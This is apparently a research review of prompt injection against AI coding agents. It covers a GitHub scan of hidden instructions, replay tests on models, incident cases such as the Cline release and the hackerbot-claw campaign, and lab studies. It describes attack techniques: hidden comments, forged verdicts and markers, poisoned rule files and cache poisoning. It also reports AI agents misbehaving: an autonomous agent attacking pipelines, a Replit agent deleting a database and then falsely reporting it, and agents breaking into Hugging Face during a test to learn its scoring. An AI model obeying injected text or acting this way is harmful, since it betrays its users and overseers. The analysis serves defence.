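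The researchers also checked the README files (introductory pages) of the two million most popular repositories, because visitors' coding agents often read them. They found text addressed to AI agents in 107 and attacks in four. The four attacks consisted of two distinct texts, each found in one repository and a renamed copy of it. One was an instruction, added by the project's lead developer, for any language model to buy a certain cryptocurrency token. The other was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long download and training job without asking the user for confirmation. The researchers found no attacks in a further scan of 250,000 new repositories of any popularity.

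### The 43 attacks

The full list of attacks in issues and pull requests is short enough to sort by goal and target.

| Goal | Triage agent | Pipeline agent | Review agent | Any agent that reads it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

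Eleven of the 16 side jobs came from one account, which filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day. The issue required any agent that took up the work to follow the account, star all its repositories and copy the one containing the issue. This is closer to spam than to sabotage. Excluding that account leaves 32 attacks, 24 of which target a specific agent that the project runs.

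A more worrying side job involved a small Discord bot that turned users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which the owner had a coding agent implement. One request also told the agent to secretly award the requester a million points and not to mention it during review. The attacker needed no technical trick, since the agent's job was to build what users asked for.

Attackers forge verdicts to get a triage agent to approve something. One issue in a Microsoft repository contained a fake internal note that it had already been reviewed, and an instruction to the classifier to mark it as passed. If the classifier's answer determines whether a more powerful agent sees the issue, the attacker can use the safety check to reach that agent.

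Many of the attackers had done some research. Nine attacks mention the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's workflow files. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Some of the attackers were probably looking for bug bounties. Six attacks send data to services that security researchers often use to confirm that a test has worked, and the accounts that still exist had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. Nakibly and Babo count these cases as attacks because such services can also receive real secrets. Nobody knows how many of the 43 came from people who would have misused a stolen token.

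The overall rate of one attack in 3.3 million items is misleading for a prominent project, because the average mostly reflects projects that attackers have no interest in. Gemini CLI had four attacks between items 21,573 and 28,901, or roughly one in 2,000, since GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence. No other repository on the list had as many attacks, and a company with an obscure repository may never see one of this kind.

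On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. One had changed and eight were gone, including seven issues that the account with eleven repositories had deleted itself. Microsoft's Wassette was the only attacked project that had deleted an attack, although maintainers may have removed others before the researchers could collect them. Some maintainers had closed the issue, which leaves the text in place. A triage agent usually reads an issue once, shortly after someone files it, so an old attack poses little further risk to that agent. But a developer who asks an assistant to search past bug reports could still bring the attack into the model's context.

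### What grew between June and September

The researchers had complete data on new issues and pull requests for four months, so they could follow the numbers over time.

| Month (2026) | New items, millions | Own agents | Content override | Defensive | Attacks | All findings | Findings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 | 35 | 40 | 43 | 15 | 133 | 7.0 |
| July | 22.0 | 84 | 72 | 41 | 5 | 202 | 9.2 |
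| August | 24.8 | 86 | 118 | 152 | 8 | 364 | 14.7 |
| September | 29.4 | 297 | 74 | 77 | 4 | 452 | 15.4 |

The total rate more than doubled between June and September, almost entirely because of projects instructing their own agents, a use that rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. The other three uses together jumped temporarily in August but were at 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September.

Excluding the one account that made 11 of June's 15 attacks, the monthly counts from June to September were 4, 5, 8 and 4. GitHub grew by 55% over this period, so the rate is a better guide than the count. It was about 0.22 attacks per million in both June and July and August and September. With only 21 attacks, however, the trend is very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly have fallen by 60% or nearly tripled between the two halves.

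The GitHub data neither confirm nor contradict the 32% rise that Google found, because they cover a different place and a later period, and the counts are too small to reveal a 32% rise. The total is also easy to misread. A headline saying that hidden AI instructions on GitHub had doubled in four months would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that attacks had doubled.

### Markers that anyone can type

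The growth in orchestration could still become a security problem. To claim an issue in one project, an agent posts a hidden comment with a random number, its name and the time. It waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the first claim gets the job. Other projects use hidden comments to hand over work or record an agent's decisions. In 986 of the 1,519 cases, a language model reads the marker as an instruction, and in the rest a script in the project's agent software looks for it. Project insiders wrote 94% of these markers, and projects' own bots another 3%.

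Since the markers are plain text in a public thread, an outsider who can comment can also type one. Suppose a review agent records its approval in a hidden comment, and a script merges any pull request whose thread contains that comment. An attacker could open a pull request and post the approval himself. This is another confused deputy, because the script has the authority to merge but can't tell from the marker alone who wrote it. GitHub records the author of every comment, and the channel is safe only if the script checks that the marker came from one of the project's own accounts.

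In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the software reading these markers checked who wrote them, so they can't say how many of the 10 projects are vulnerable. They found no attack that copied a marker a project uses. The forged note in Microsoft's repository came closest, but the attacker had invented its format.

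Attackers may have had little reason to act so far, because the median repository that uses such markers has a single star and the five largest users account for 56% of the findings. But the number of projects with these markers among new issues and pull requests rose from 11 in June to 69 in September. The true number is probably much higher, because agents coordinate largely in comments and the researchers saw only a small sample of those.

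### Replaying the attacks

To test whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave them to five current models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targets, with short standing instructions and four simulated tools, including a command shell and a function for posting comments. The researchers recorded the tool calls each model requested but did not execute them. They ran every attack twice on each model, once in its original form and once without the HTML comments. They counted a model as complying only if it took the attacker's action when the comments were present and not when they were removed.

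GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models tested, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). The other four (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) complied with none. Luna complied with four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. This makes sense because triage agents normally apply labels but don't normally send a machine's settings to strangers. A company might well choose a small model for triage, since the agent runs on every new issue and larger models cost more.

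Some of the resistance consisted of returning no answer at all, which Opus did in 22 of the 43 runs with hidden text and Sonnet did in 16. A triage agent that returns nothing leaks nothing but leaves the issue unsorted, so an outsider could use hidden text to keep an issue from being processed. With the hidden text removed, Opus still gave no answer in 6 runs and Sonnet in 4, apparently because of something in the visible text. With the hidden text present, Sonnet and Haiku also often completed the legitimate task and pointed out the injection.

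No model complied once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. This was certain to happen because the study included only attacks hidden in such comments. The result shows that a filter of this kind would have stopped these 43 attacks, but it provides no evidence about attacks in visible text. The filter would also have deleted every project's legitimate markers, so the researchers prefer to filter hidden text according to who wrote it.

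The success rates are rough. For Luna, 8 out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 33%, and for each of the other models, 0 out of 43 is compatible with a rate of up to about 8%. The researchers ran each attack only once on each model and could judge only the first step of attacks with several steps. The attackers had also written their texts for other agents with other instructions, and could not revise them after a failure. On the other hand, real projects may have defences that the simulation lacked.

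### What the counts leave out

The GitHub count covers only hidden text. It would miss the invented bug report about failing exports, because the last sentence, which asks for the test machine's settings, is visible to anyone who opens the issue. Published exploits against GitHub agents have also used visible text, such as pull request titles. An attacker has little reason to hide anything if they expect the agent to read the issue before any human does, as happens with automatic triage. The attacks left out could easily outnumber the 43 counted.

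The researchers also did not look at code, commit messages or instruction files, although instruction files are an attractive place for an injection. Public scans cannot reach private repositories or company email. Strangers usually can't file issues in a private repository, but their text can still get there through a software package or a customer's support ticket. The web studies depend on known phrases, so they would probably miss a politely worded request in a page of documentation.

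A count also gives every text the same weight. Thousands of web pages containing requests for random numbers matter less to a software company than one GitHub issue used to steal a publishing token from a popular project's pipeline. The text alone doesn't show whether an attack worked. The hidden comment in the Gemini CLI bug report is still online, but someone would have to check the logs of the job that read it to learn whether the deduplication agent followed it.

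## Reported vulnerabilities and attacks, 2025 to 2026

Case reports, unlike counts of planted text, sometimes show whether an agent followed the planted instructions, because investigators can reconstruct an attack from job logs, deleted posts and published software. Some are disclosures, in which researchers attack a product, or a copy of it, and describe the result after telling the vendor. Others describe what an attacker did to real users. News coverage often mixes the two and tends to call an incident prompt injection if it involved an AI agent at all.

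### What researchers showed to be possible

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on GitHub's MCP server that Willison later used to illustrate the lethal trifecta. When asked to look through a public repository's open issues, a user's assistant read one that the researchers had planted and copied private information into a public pull request. The researchers owned all the accounts involved, so nobody was harmed. They attributed the problem to how agents combine the server's tools, not to a bug in the server's code.

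In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed only an email. In the demonstration that Hive Security describes, Copilot processed the email while summarising a mailbox and then sent out files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, although the recipient had never opened the message. The flaw received a CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

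GeminiJack worked similarly on Google's enterprise search. The instructions were in shared documents or calendar entries, and an employee's ordinary search could bring them into the model's context. Google responded by separating two of its products, according to Help Net Security.

The next disclosures concerned build pipelines. In December 2025 Aikido Security published PromptPwnd, its name for a common mistake in GitHub workflows, which is to insert text from an issue or pull request into the prompt of an agent that has both tools and credentials. Any repository with this arrangement is exposed, whichever company made the model. Comment and Control, which the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues disclosed in April 2026, applied the same idea to GitHub agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The attacker put instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments, and the agents could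 return credentials through GitHub too, so blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would not have been enough to stop the attack.

A disclosure proves that an attack can work in at least one configuration. Researchers choose their targets and rarely write up their failures, so disclosures don't show how often an attack works. The vendor has often fixed the specific flaw by the time anyone reads about it.

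### The unauthorised Cline release

The best-documented case in which prompt injection probably led to a release that reached users involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to triage issues, which ran whenever anyone opened one. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt of an agent that could run shell commands, a mistake Aikido had described shortly before.

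Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed that a title posing as an error message could get the agent to install a software package from an attacker's copy of the repository. The installation ran the attacker's code before the model could inspect it. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, and complied in every test Khan ran on a mirror of Cline's repository.

The agent's token could only read the code and edit issues, so a permissions audit might well have approved it. The danger came from the cache, where GitHub jobs store files for later jobs to reuse. The triage job could write to the same cache that Cline's nightly release job read from. GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cached file, but it discards old files once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk, put tampered files in place of the discarded ones, and wait for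 the release job to run them. That job had tokens for publishing Cline to three software registries. The tokens were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish regular releases.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up several times and published his findings on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

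Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the triage agent, but he doesn't present a log of anyone doing so. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, supplies much of the missing evidence. In a public archive of GitHub activity, he found a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely matched one of Khan's test injections. It came from an account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first i. Within about five minutes, the account's owner had closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan had also noticed that several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, in a way characteristic of a cache-poisoning tool he had published.

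Together, these facts are strong circumstantial evidence that prompt injection was the first step. The log of the 28 January triage job would settle the question, because it would contain any commands the agent ran. When Khan published his post, he thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in but wasn't certain.

The injected issue appeared 12 days before Khan's post, so the attacker could not have got the idea from the post. Khan had tested the attack in a public repository, and Bargury concludes that the attacker found it there. Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter, because the added software was harmless and the same account had just tried a different attack on a test repository belonging to New Relic. Someone else could have published version 2.3.0. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody had established who was responsible or what they wanted.

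LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. That figure does not show that 4,000 machines were compromised, since one machine can download a package many times and automated builds download packages too. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low, in part because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. But the attacker's restraint, rather than any defence, spared Cline's users a worse outcome, since whoever held the token could have published a version that copied every user's cloud keys.

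Cline could have stopped the attack at several points that did not involve the model. A release job that did not use the cache would have kept the publishing tokens out of the attacker's reach. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, the attacker could not have used it on the 17th.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Within days of the Cline release, an account called hackerbot-claw was attacking pipelines across GitHub. Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026) lists at least seven targets between 21 February and 2 March, including repositories owned by Microsoft and DataDog and the popular vulnerability scanner Trivy. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The AI was the attacker, and the victims did not need to use AI themselves, but the campaign often appears in articles about prompt injection because an AI was involved.

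The campaign targeted ordinary workflow flaws in six of the seven repositories. Some workflows ran code from a stranger's pull request with the repository's own credentials. Others pasted the name of a branch or file into a shell command, so an attacker could hide a command in the name. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), the Open Source Security Foundation's advisory on the campaign, describes both kinds of flaw and does not list prompt injection among the attack patterns.

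The exception was the ambient-code/platform repository, where Claude reviewed incoming pull requests. The attacker tried config-file injection, replacing the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to deface the introductory page, commit the change and post a fake approval. The workflow loaded the attacker's version as trusted guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack, refused and warned the maintainers. It refused again when the attacker rewrote the instructions to look like the project's review policy.

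Sharma notes that the agent also had no tools for changing files or committing code, which was a second safeguard. It could still post comments, so only the model's refusal prevented the fake approval. Two refusals by one model are encouraging but provide little evidence of how it would respond to the next attempt.

Reports of the campaign disagree about how successful it was. Sharma says in one place that the attacker ran code in at least four repositories, and in another that it was at least six. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirms three. Some of the difference comes from how much weight they give to indirect evidence. For the Microsoft and DataDog repositories, Sharma relied largely on unexplained pauses of two to three minutes in the job logs. Cohen also calls the attacker's account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", which is sensible because an account's description of itself can't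 establish that no human was helping.

Trivy suffered the worst damage. The attacker stole a powerful access token, made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a tampered extension for code editors. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* traces the theft to a throwaway account that was probably used to take the token about five hours before the main campaign began. One of Trivy's maintainers thinks the same attacker controlled this account and the one used in the main campaign. Aqua Security (2026), which develops Trivy, attributes the theft to a misconfiguration in its GitHub Actions environment.

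As at Cline, a second attack was possible because credentials had not been fully replaced after the first. According to Trend Micro, Aqua Security did not replace all of its credentials at once, and the attackers may have seen the new ones. On 19 March an attacker used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. That led to the theft of the publishing token for LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to call language models. Help Net Security reports that users downloaded LiteLLM nearly 47,000 times in the three hours when a tampered version was available.

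Help Net Security blames hackerbot-claw for the LiteLLM attack, whereas Trend Micro attributes the March attack on Trivy to a group called TeamPCP. Help Net Security's headline also attributes most security failures of AI agents to prompt injection, and the article uses LiteLLM as its opening example. Yet none of these accounts identifies a prompt injection between the theft of Trivy's token and the tampering with LiteLLM's packages, so the case is not a sound basis for estimating a company's exposure to prompt injection.

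### When the prompt is the payload

The tampered Trivy extension used its victims' own AI agents. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes malicious code in version 1.8.12 that used a developer's local coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the extension tried to run various AI tools with a prompt for this purpose and to publish the results in a GitHub repository. The attacker refined the method in version 1.8.13.

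Robert estimates that the extension was available for about 34 hours and reports that no public repository exists under the name it would have used. This suggests few or no thefts, but any stolen data could have gone to private repositories, or someone could have deleted the public ones.

In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into an official update of the Amazon Q extension, Amazon's coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files, shut down cloud servers and remove cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later. It said in its security bulletin that a GitHub token with excessive permissions had allowed the tampering, and that a syntax error had prevented the added code from running. No customer is known to have lost anything.

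Both cases meet the broad definition of prompt injection, since an agent was meant to receive instructions that its user had not given. But the attacker had already placed code in a program on the developer's machine, and that program would pass the prompt to the agent as if the developer had typed it. Tighter control over who can publish an extension might have stopped these attacks. Filtering untrusted text would not have, because the attacks did not rely on the model mistaking a web page or an issue for a command.

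An attacker who can already run code might still prefer to use the agent. The agent may have access to the user's files and cloud account, and it can search for secrets without the attacker knowing where they are. A scanner that looks for malicious code may also miss instructions written in English.

### Failures without an attacker

Agents have also caused serious damage without prompt injection. In 2025 a coding assistant at Replit deleted a production database after its user told it to change nothing, then falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Tighter permissions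 help against both prompt injection and failures like these, but a filter for hostile text would not have helped Replit's user. Counting such failures as prompt injection exaggerates what attackers have achieved.

### Tools for sale

In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint published *Notes from Underground*, which reported finding tools for indirect prompt injection on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents. In August several articles based on this research, including Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), covered criminals' growing interest in the technique.

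Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the week could read an attacker's instructions in the agenda even if nobody has clicked on the invitation. In one example, the agent was to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. Another tool put the prompt in the text description of an image in an online advertisement, where human visitors would not normally see it.

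Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that every method works. In one PDF, for example, the instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never read. The researchers had not seen criminals use indirect prompt injection regularly or at scale, and they speculate that attackers have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. They also acknowledge that most reporting on prompt injection comes from research and speculation rather than real attacks. That admission is fairly credible because Proofpoint would gain from a more alarming conclusion.

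An advertisement is evidence that someone is trying to sell a product, but not that it works or has buyers. The tools Proofpoint describes are aimed at office assistants and browsing agents. They could still affect developers whose assistants read email or the web, but the report doesn't cover build pipelines. Attacking those pipelines already costs little. Khan's cache tool is free, and the Cline attacker seems to have copied the injection from a public page.

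### From one user's documents to everyone's software

The cases in date order show what the attacker stood to gain from each.

| Date | Case | Entry point | What the attacker could reach | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | GitHub MCP server | Issue in a public repository | A user's private repositories | Demonstration only |
| June 2025 | EchoLeak | Email | An employee's files and messages | Demonstration only |
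| July 2025 | Amazon Q extension | Tampered update | Users' files and cloud accounts | Reached users; no known damage |
| December 2025 | PromptPwnd | Issues and pull requests | Pipeline credentials | Demonstration only |
| January to February 2026 | Cline | Issue title | Tokens for publishing to all users | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release |
| February 2026 | hackerbot-claw's attack on ambient-code | Instruction file | Public comments, including a fake approval | Claude refused |
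| February to March 2026 | Trivy extension | Tampered update | Secrets on users' machines | Reached users; no known theft |
| April 2026 | Comment and Control | Pull request titles, issues and comments | Pipeline credentials | Demonstration only |

The two disclosures from the first half of 2025 concerned private documents, and an attacker would have needed to reach each victim separately. The later disclosures concerned credentials. Losing these is more serious because a thief with a stolen publishing token can change software on other people's machines. In Cline's case, a single issue title could have led to malicious updates for millions of developers.

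One obvious reason for the change is that agents have more permissions. EchoLeak exploited an assistant that could search and summarise, whereas Cline's triage agent could run any command. Khan points out that an attacker previously had to contribute code or compromise a maintainer to get into a pipeline like Cline's. Rizwan compares Cline's arrangement to giving every GitHub user shell access.

Eight cases are too few to establish a trend, and the attacks don't grow steadily in scale. The Amazon Q update threatened a whole user base in July 2025, while the criminal tools of July 2026 still target one mailbox at a time. Researchers may also have turned to pipelines because the subject had become interesting. Only the Cline case involves both a probable indirect injection and a confirmed effect on users, which was an unwanted but harmless program.

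### Why the public record is incomplete

Disclosures tend to involve systems that researchers can examine and have a reason to. A public repository's workflow file often shows which agent runs, who can start it and which tools it has, so researchers can find vulnerable projects without the owner's help. A company's private pipeline might have the same flaw for years without outsiders knowing. Bug bounties and publicity also draw researchers to well-known products, which may be one reason so many of the 43 hidden attacks on GitHub targeted prominent organisations.

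BoostSecurity identified three accounts that attacked the New Relic repository on a single day in January 2026, but the attacks may not have been the start of a campaign. Bargury believes New Relic had set up the repository for bug bounty hunters. BoostSecurity thinks it may have been a training exercise that a real attacker also used for practice. A count of attempted attacks would include these even if some were only practice.

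CVE counts have a different bias, toward flaws in widely used products, because a CVE number is usually meant to help users identify which version to replace. The Trivy extension fits this system well because users had to remove version 1.8.12. A badly configured workflow in one repository fits poorly because nobody else has to install anything. Cline's security advisory covered the unauthorised release, not the triage agent that probably made it possible. A model's general tendency to follow injected text doesn't fit at all, because there is no corrected version to recommend.

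Flaws in the harness are more likely to receive CVE numbers than prompt injections are. Help Net Security describes one in the coding editor Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, which let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that commands on an approved list ran the attacker's code. Another, CVE-2025-59532, allowed the output of OpenAI's Codex to redefine the limits of its own sandbox (the restricted area in which the agent is supposed to work). Injected instructions could exploit such flaws, but vendors could fix the flaws as ordinary software bugs. CVE records therefore include many faulty restraints around agents but few injections.

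The latest version of OWASP's report on AI agent security catalogues CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. It also lists the projects with the most security advisories, led by the workflow tool n8n with 57 and Claude Code with 22. A high number could mean that a project has many flaws, that many researchers are studying it or that its developers are unusually open about them. Cline isn't in the top five, even though it had the clearest incident.

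OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten main risks for agents. This is probably the basis for Help Net Security's claim that prompt injection causes most failures, but a technique can be relevant to six categories and still cause only a small share of incidents. The catalogue also includes postmark-mcp, an MCP server whose publisher released 15 clean versions before adding a line that stole data. An agent used the server, but ordinary malicious code, not prompt injection, stole the data.

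A company can report only the attacks it notices. An injected agent can be hard to notice because it uses valid credentials and its actions look like normal work, such as installing a package or posting a comment. The Cline attacker renamed and closed the issue within minutes, and it later disappeared. At ambient-code, the workflow's settings kept Claude's reasoning out of the main log, and investigators found that reasoning only because GitHub's job summary had preserved a copy. If the model had followed the injected instructions without mentioning them, the maintainers might have had to work out the cause from a strange comment.

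Stolen credentials are especially hard to notice. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working publishing tokens for Cline, and Khan passed the message on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. There had been none yet, but comparing releases with the source code can reveal a stolen token only after someone has used it. The npm page where Cline checked its remaining tokens also did not list the stolen one.

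## Laboratory tests of models and coding tools

If an attacker filed 50 malicious issues and hijacked one agent, the public record would probably show a single incident, because nobody would report the 49 failures. In a laboratory test, researchers make or record every attempt, so they can calculate how often an attack works under the conditions they chose.

### What the rate counts

A test needs a legitimate task, a planted instruction and a rule for judging the outcome. For example, researchers might ask an agent to fix a bug, add a comment to the bug report telling the agent to insert a backdoor, and have a script check the agent's changes for the backdoor. Many tests simulate some of the agent's tools, which is cheaper and safer than attacking a running pipeline. Attack success rates from different tests aren't always comparable, because researchers don't all count successes and attempts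 the same way.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defended models, defines a successful attack in two ways. In its competition for human attackers, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. In its automated attacks, completing the attacker's task was enough. An attack that made the agent steal a file and then abandon the user's task would therefore count as a success only in the automated tests.

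The choice of denominator can matter even more. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds five times, each time in a different scenario. The success rate is 0.5% per attempt and 50% per scenario. The per-scenario rate is more useful to a company that wants to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually get in, but headlines often include only one of the two.

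### Cursor and Copilot with a poisoned rule file

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two popular coding editors with a framework called AIShellJack. They wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They put each instruction into a rule file, an instruction file that developers often download from the internet, and loaded the file into a project. A script then prompted the agent to refactor the code according to the rules and, for up to three minutes, logged the commands the agent ran.

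The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. Both were set to approve all terminal commands automatically, with no list of forbidden commands. When Cursor selected the model automatically, it carried out 66.9% to 84.1% of the injected instructions, depending on the project.

On one of the projects, the researchers also compared editors and models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 41.1% of the instructions in Copilot and roughly 75% in Cursor. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 52.2% in Copilot and 69.1% in Cursor. The editor made a bigger difference than the model, although the researchers ran each test only once and couldn't see inside either product to find out why.

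The rule for success was fairly lenient. A command counted if it matched at least a fifth of the expected one, or if any part of it other than routine setup matched. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the automatic judgement was nearly always right about whether an attack had started. However, only 89.6% of the successes had fully carried out the intended action. Counting only those would lower the 84% success rate to about 75%.

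Some of the intended actions were also fairly innocuous. Commands for exploring the machine, such as listing its settings, succeeded 91.1% of the time, but a coding agent might well run those anyway. Exfiltration had the lowest success rate of any category, at 55.6%, based on only nine instructions.

The attack's success depended heavily on wording. The standard template presented the malicious command as a mandatory first step for debugging, and in a smaller test with 20 instructions it succeeded 15 times. When the researchers kept the debugging excuse but removed the heading that made the step mandatory, the template never succeeded. So the 84% describes one effective template on one mid-2025 product, Cursor, with every confirmation prompt switched off, and a security team can't use it as an estimate for its own developers. It isn't an upper limit either, because the researchers took openly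 hostile words out of the instructions but didn't use the more advanced disguises available to a real attacker.

Confirmation prompts might have offered only limited protection. In another test, the researchers told the agent to write the malicious commands into the project's source code, and the resulting file contained them in 277 of 314 cases. A developer who later ran the program would also run the attacker's commands, without a confirmation prompt from the editor.

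*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 2025 results, a range of 41% to 84% for the same versions of Cursor and Copilot, so it doesn't show that the 2026 products are equally vulnerable.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

People are better than fixed templates at finding attacks that work on a particular model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

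The competition had 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents working in software repositories. Participants could fill in one piece of outside text, such as a comment or a configuration file. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually know less. On the other hand, the attack had to succeed within one agent turn, and in 34 of the 41 scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide what it had done.

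| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

These two models had the lowest and highest attack success rates per attempt. The results exclude the four scenarios of a preliminary round. An article could accurately report either that 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded or that attackers succeeded against it in 35% of scenarios.

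The success rates are lower because an attack counts only if the model's answer conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it about half the time. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only about a quarter of cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For an agent in a build pipeline, the rate of harmful actions, concealed or not, is more relevant, because nobody may be reading the agent's answer and reporting the theft of a token does not undo it.

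Opus 4.5 is also the model that ran Cline's triage agent and complied in every one of Khan's tests. The two results are compatible because the 0.5% rate counts every participant's attempts, including unpolished first ones, whereas Khan was repeating an attack he had already adapted to Cline's workflow. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the models that had originally fallen for them, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The low rate therefore reflects how hard it is to find a working attack, and an attacker who has found one can expect to reuse it.

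Attacks also carry over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to develop the attack on a strong one.

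Across the 13 models, general ability was only weakly related to resistance, and with so few models the relationship could easily be due to chance. The developer mattered more, and Claude and GPT models had the lowest rates of successful attacks. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for some caution, but participants saw only made-up names for the models, so they could not deliberately go easier on a particular developer's models.

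### The review behind "exceeding 85%"

Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies is often cited for the claim that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time. In the abstract, the figure applies only to adaptive attacks (ones revised in response to the defence) against the best available defences. Quotations that omit this condition present it as the success rate of attacks on coding assistants in general.

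The authors took their success rates mainly from three sources, rather than averaging the results of 78 studies or running their own tests. One source, IDEsaster, is a catalogue of vulnerabilities in coding editors. The other two measure quite different things.

MCPSecBench is a set of 17 types of attack on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. More than 85% of the attacks compromised at least one of the platforms tested. This figure can be much higher than the average success rate across platforms. If each attack compromised exactly one of three platforms, for example, the figure would be 100% but the average success rate would be only a third.

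The third source is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot list its results for six defences, with attack success rates from 78% to 93%. Only three are above 85%, so their table doesn't support the claim in the abstract for every defence, let alone every product.

The review also misreports AIShellJack's results. It says the instructions succeeded most often at exfiltration (84%) and least often at establishing lasting access (41%). The original study reports 55.6% for exfiltration, the lowest of any category, and 62.7% for establishing lasting access. The 84% and 41% are the highest and lowest overall rates across projects, editors and models. The review is a useful guide to published types of attack, but the original studies are a better source for figures.

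### Do newer models resist better?

A fair comparison over time needs the same attacks and the same rule for success, and the competition makes one possible. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on all the original models and on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

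This comparison slightly favors the newer model, because some of the attacks were selected for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for beating its successor. But at most 369 attacks were selected that way, and even if all of them had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again, the rest would still have succeeded against it about 36% of the time, so most of the improvement is real, at least against these attacks.

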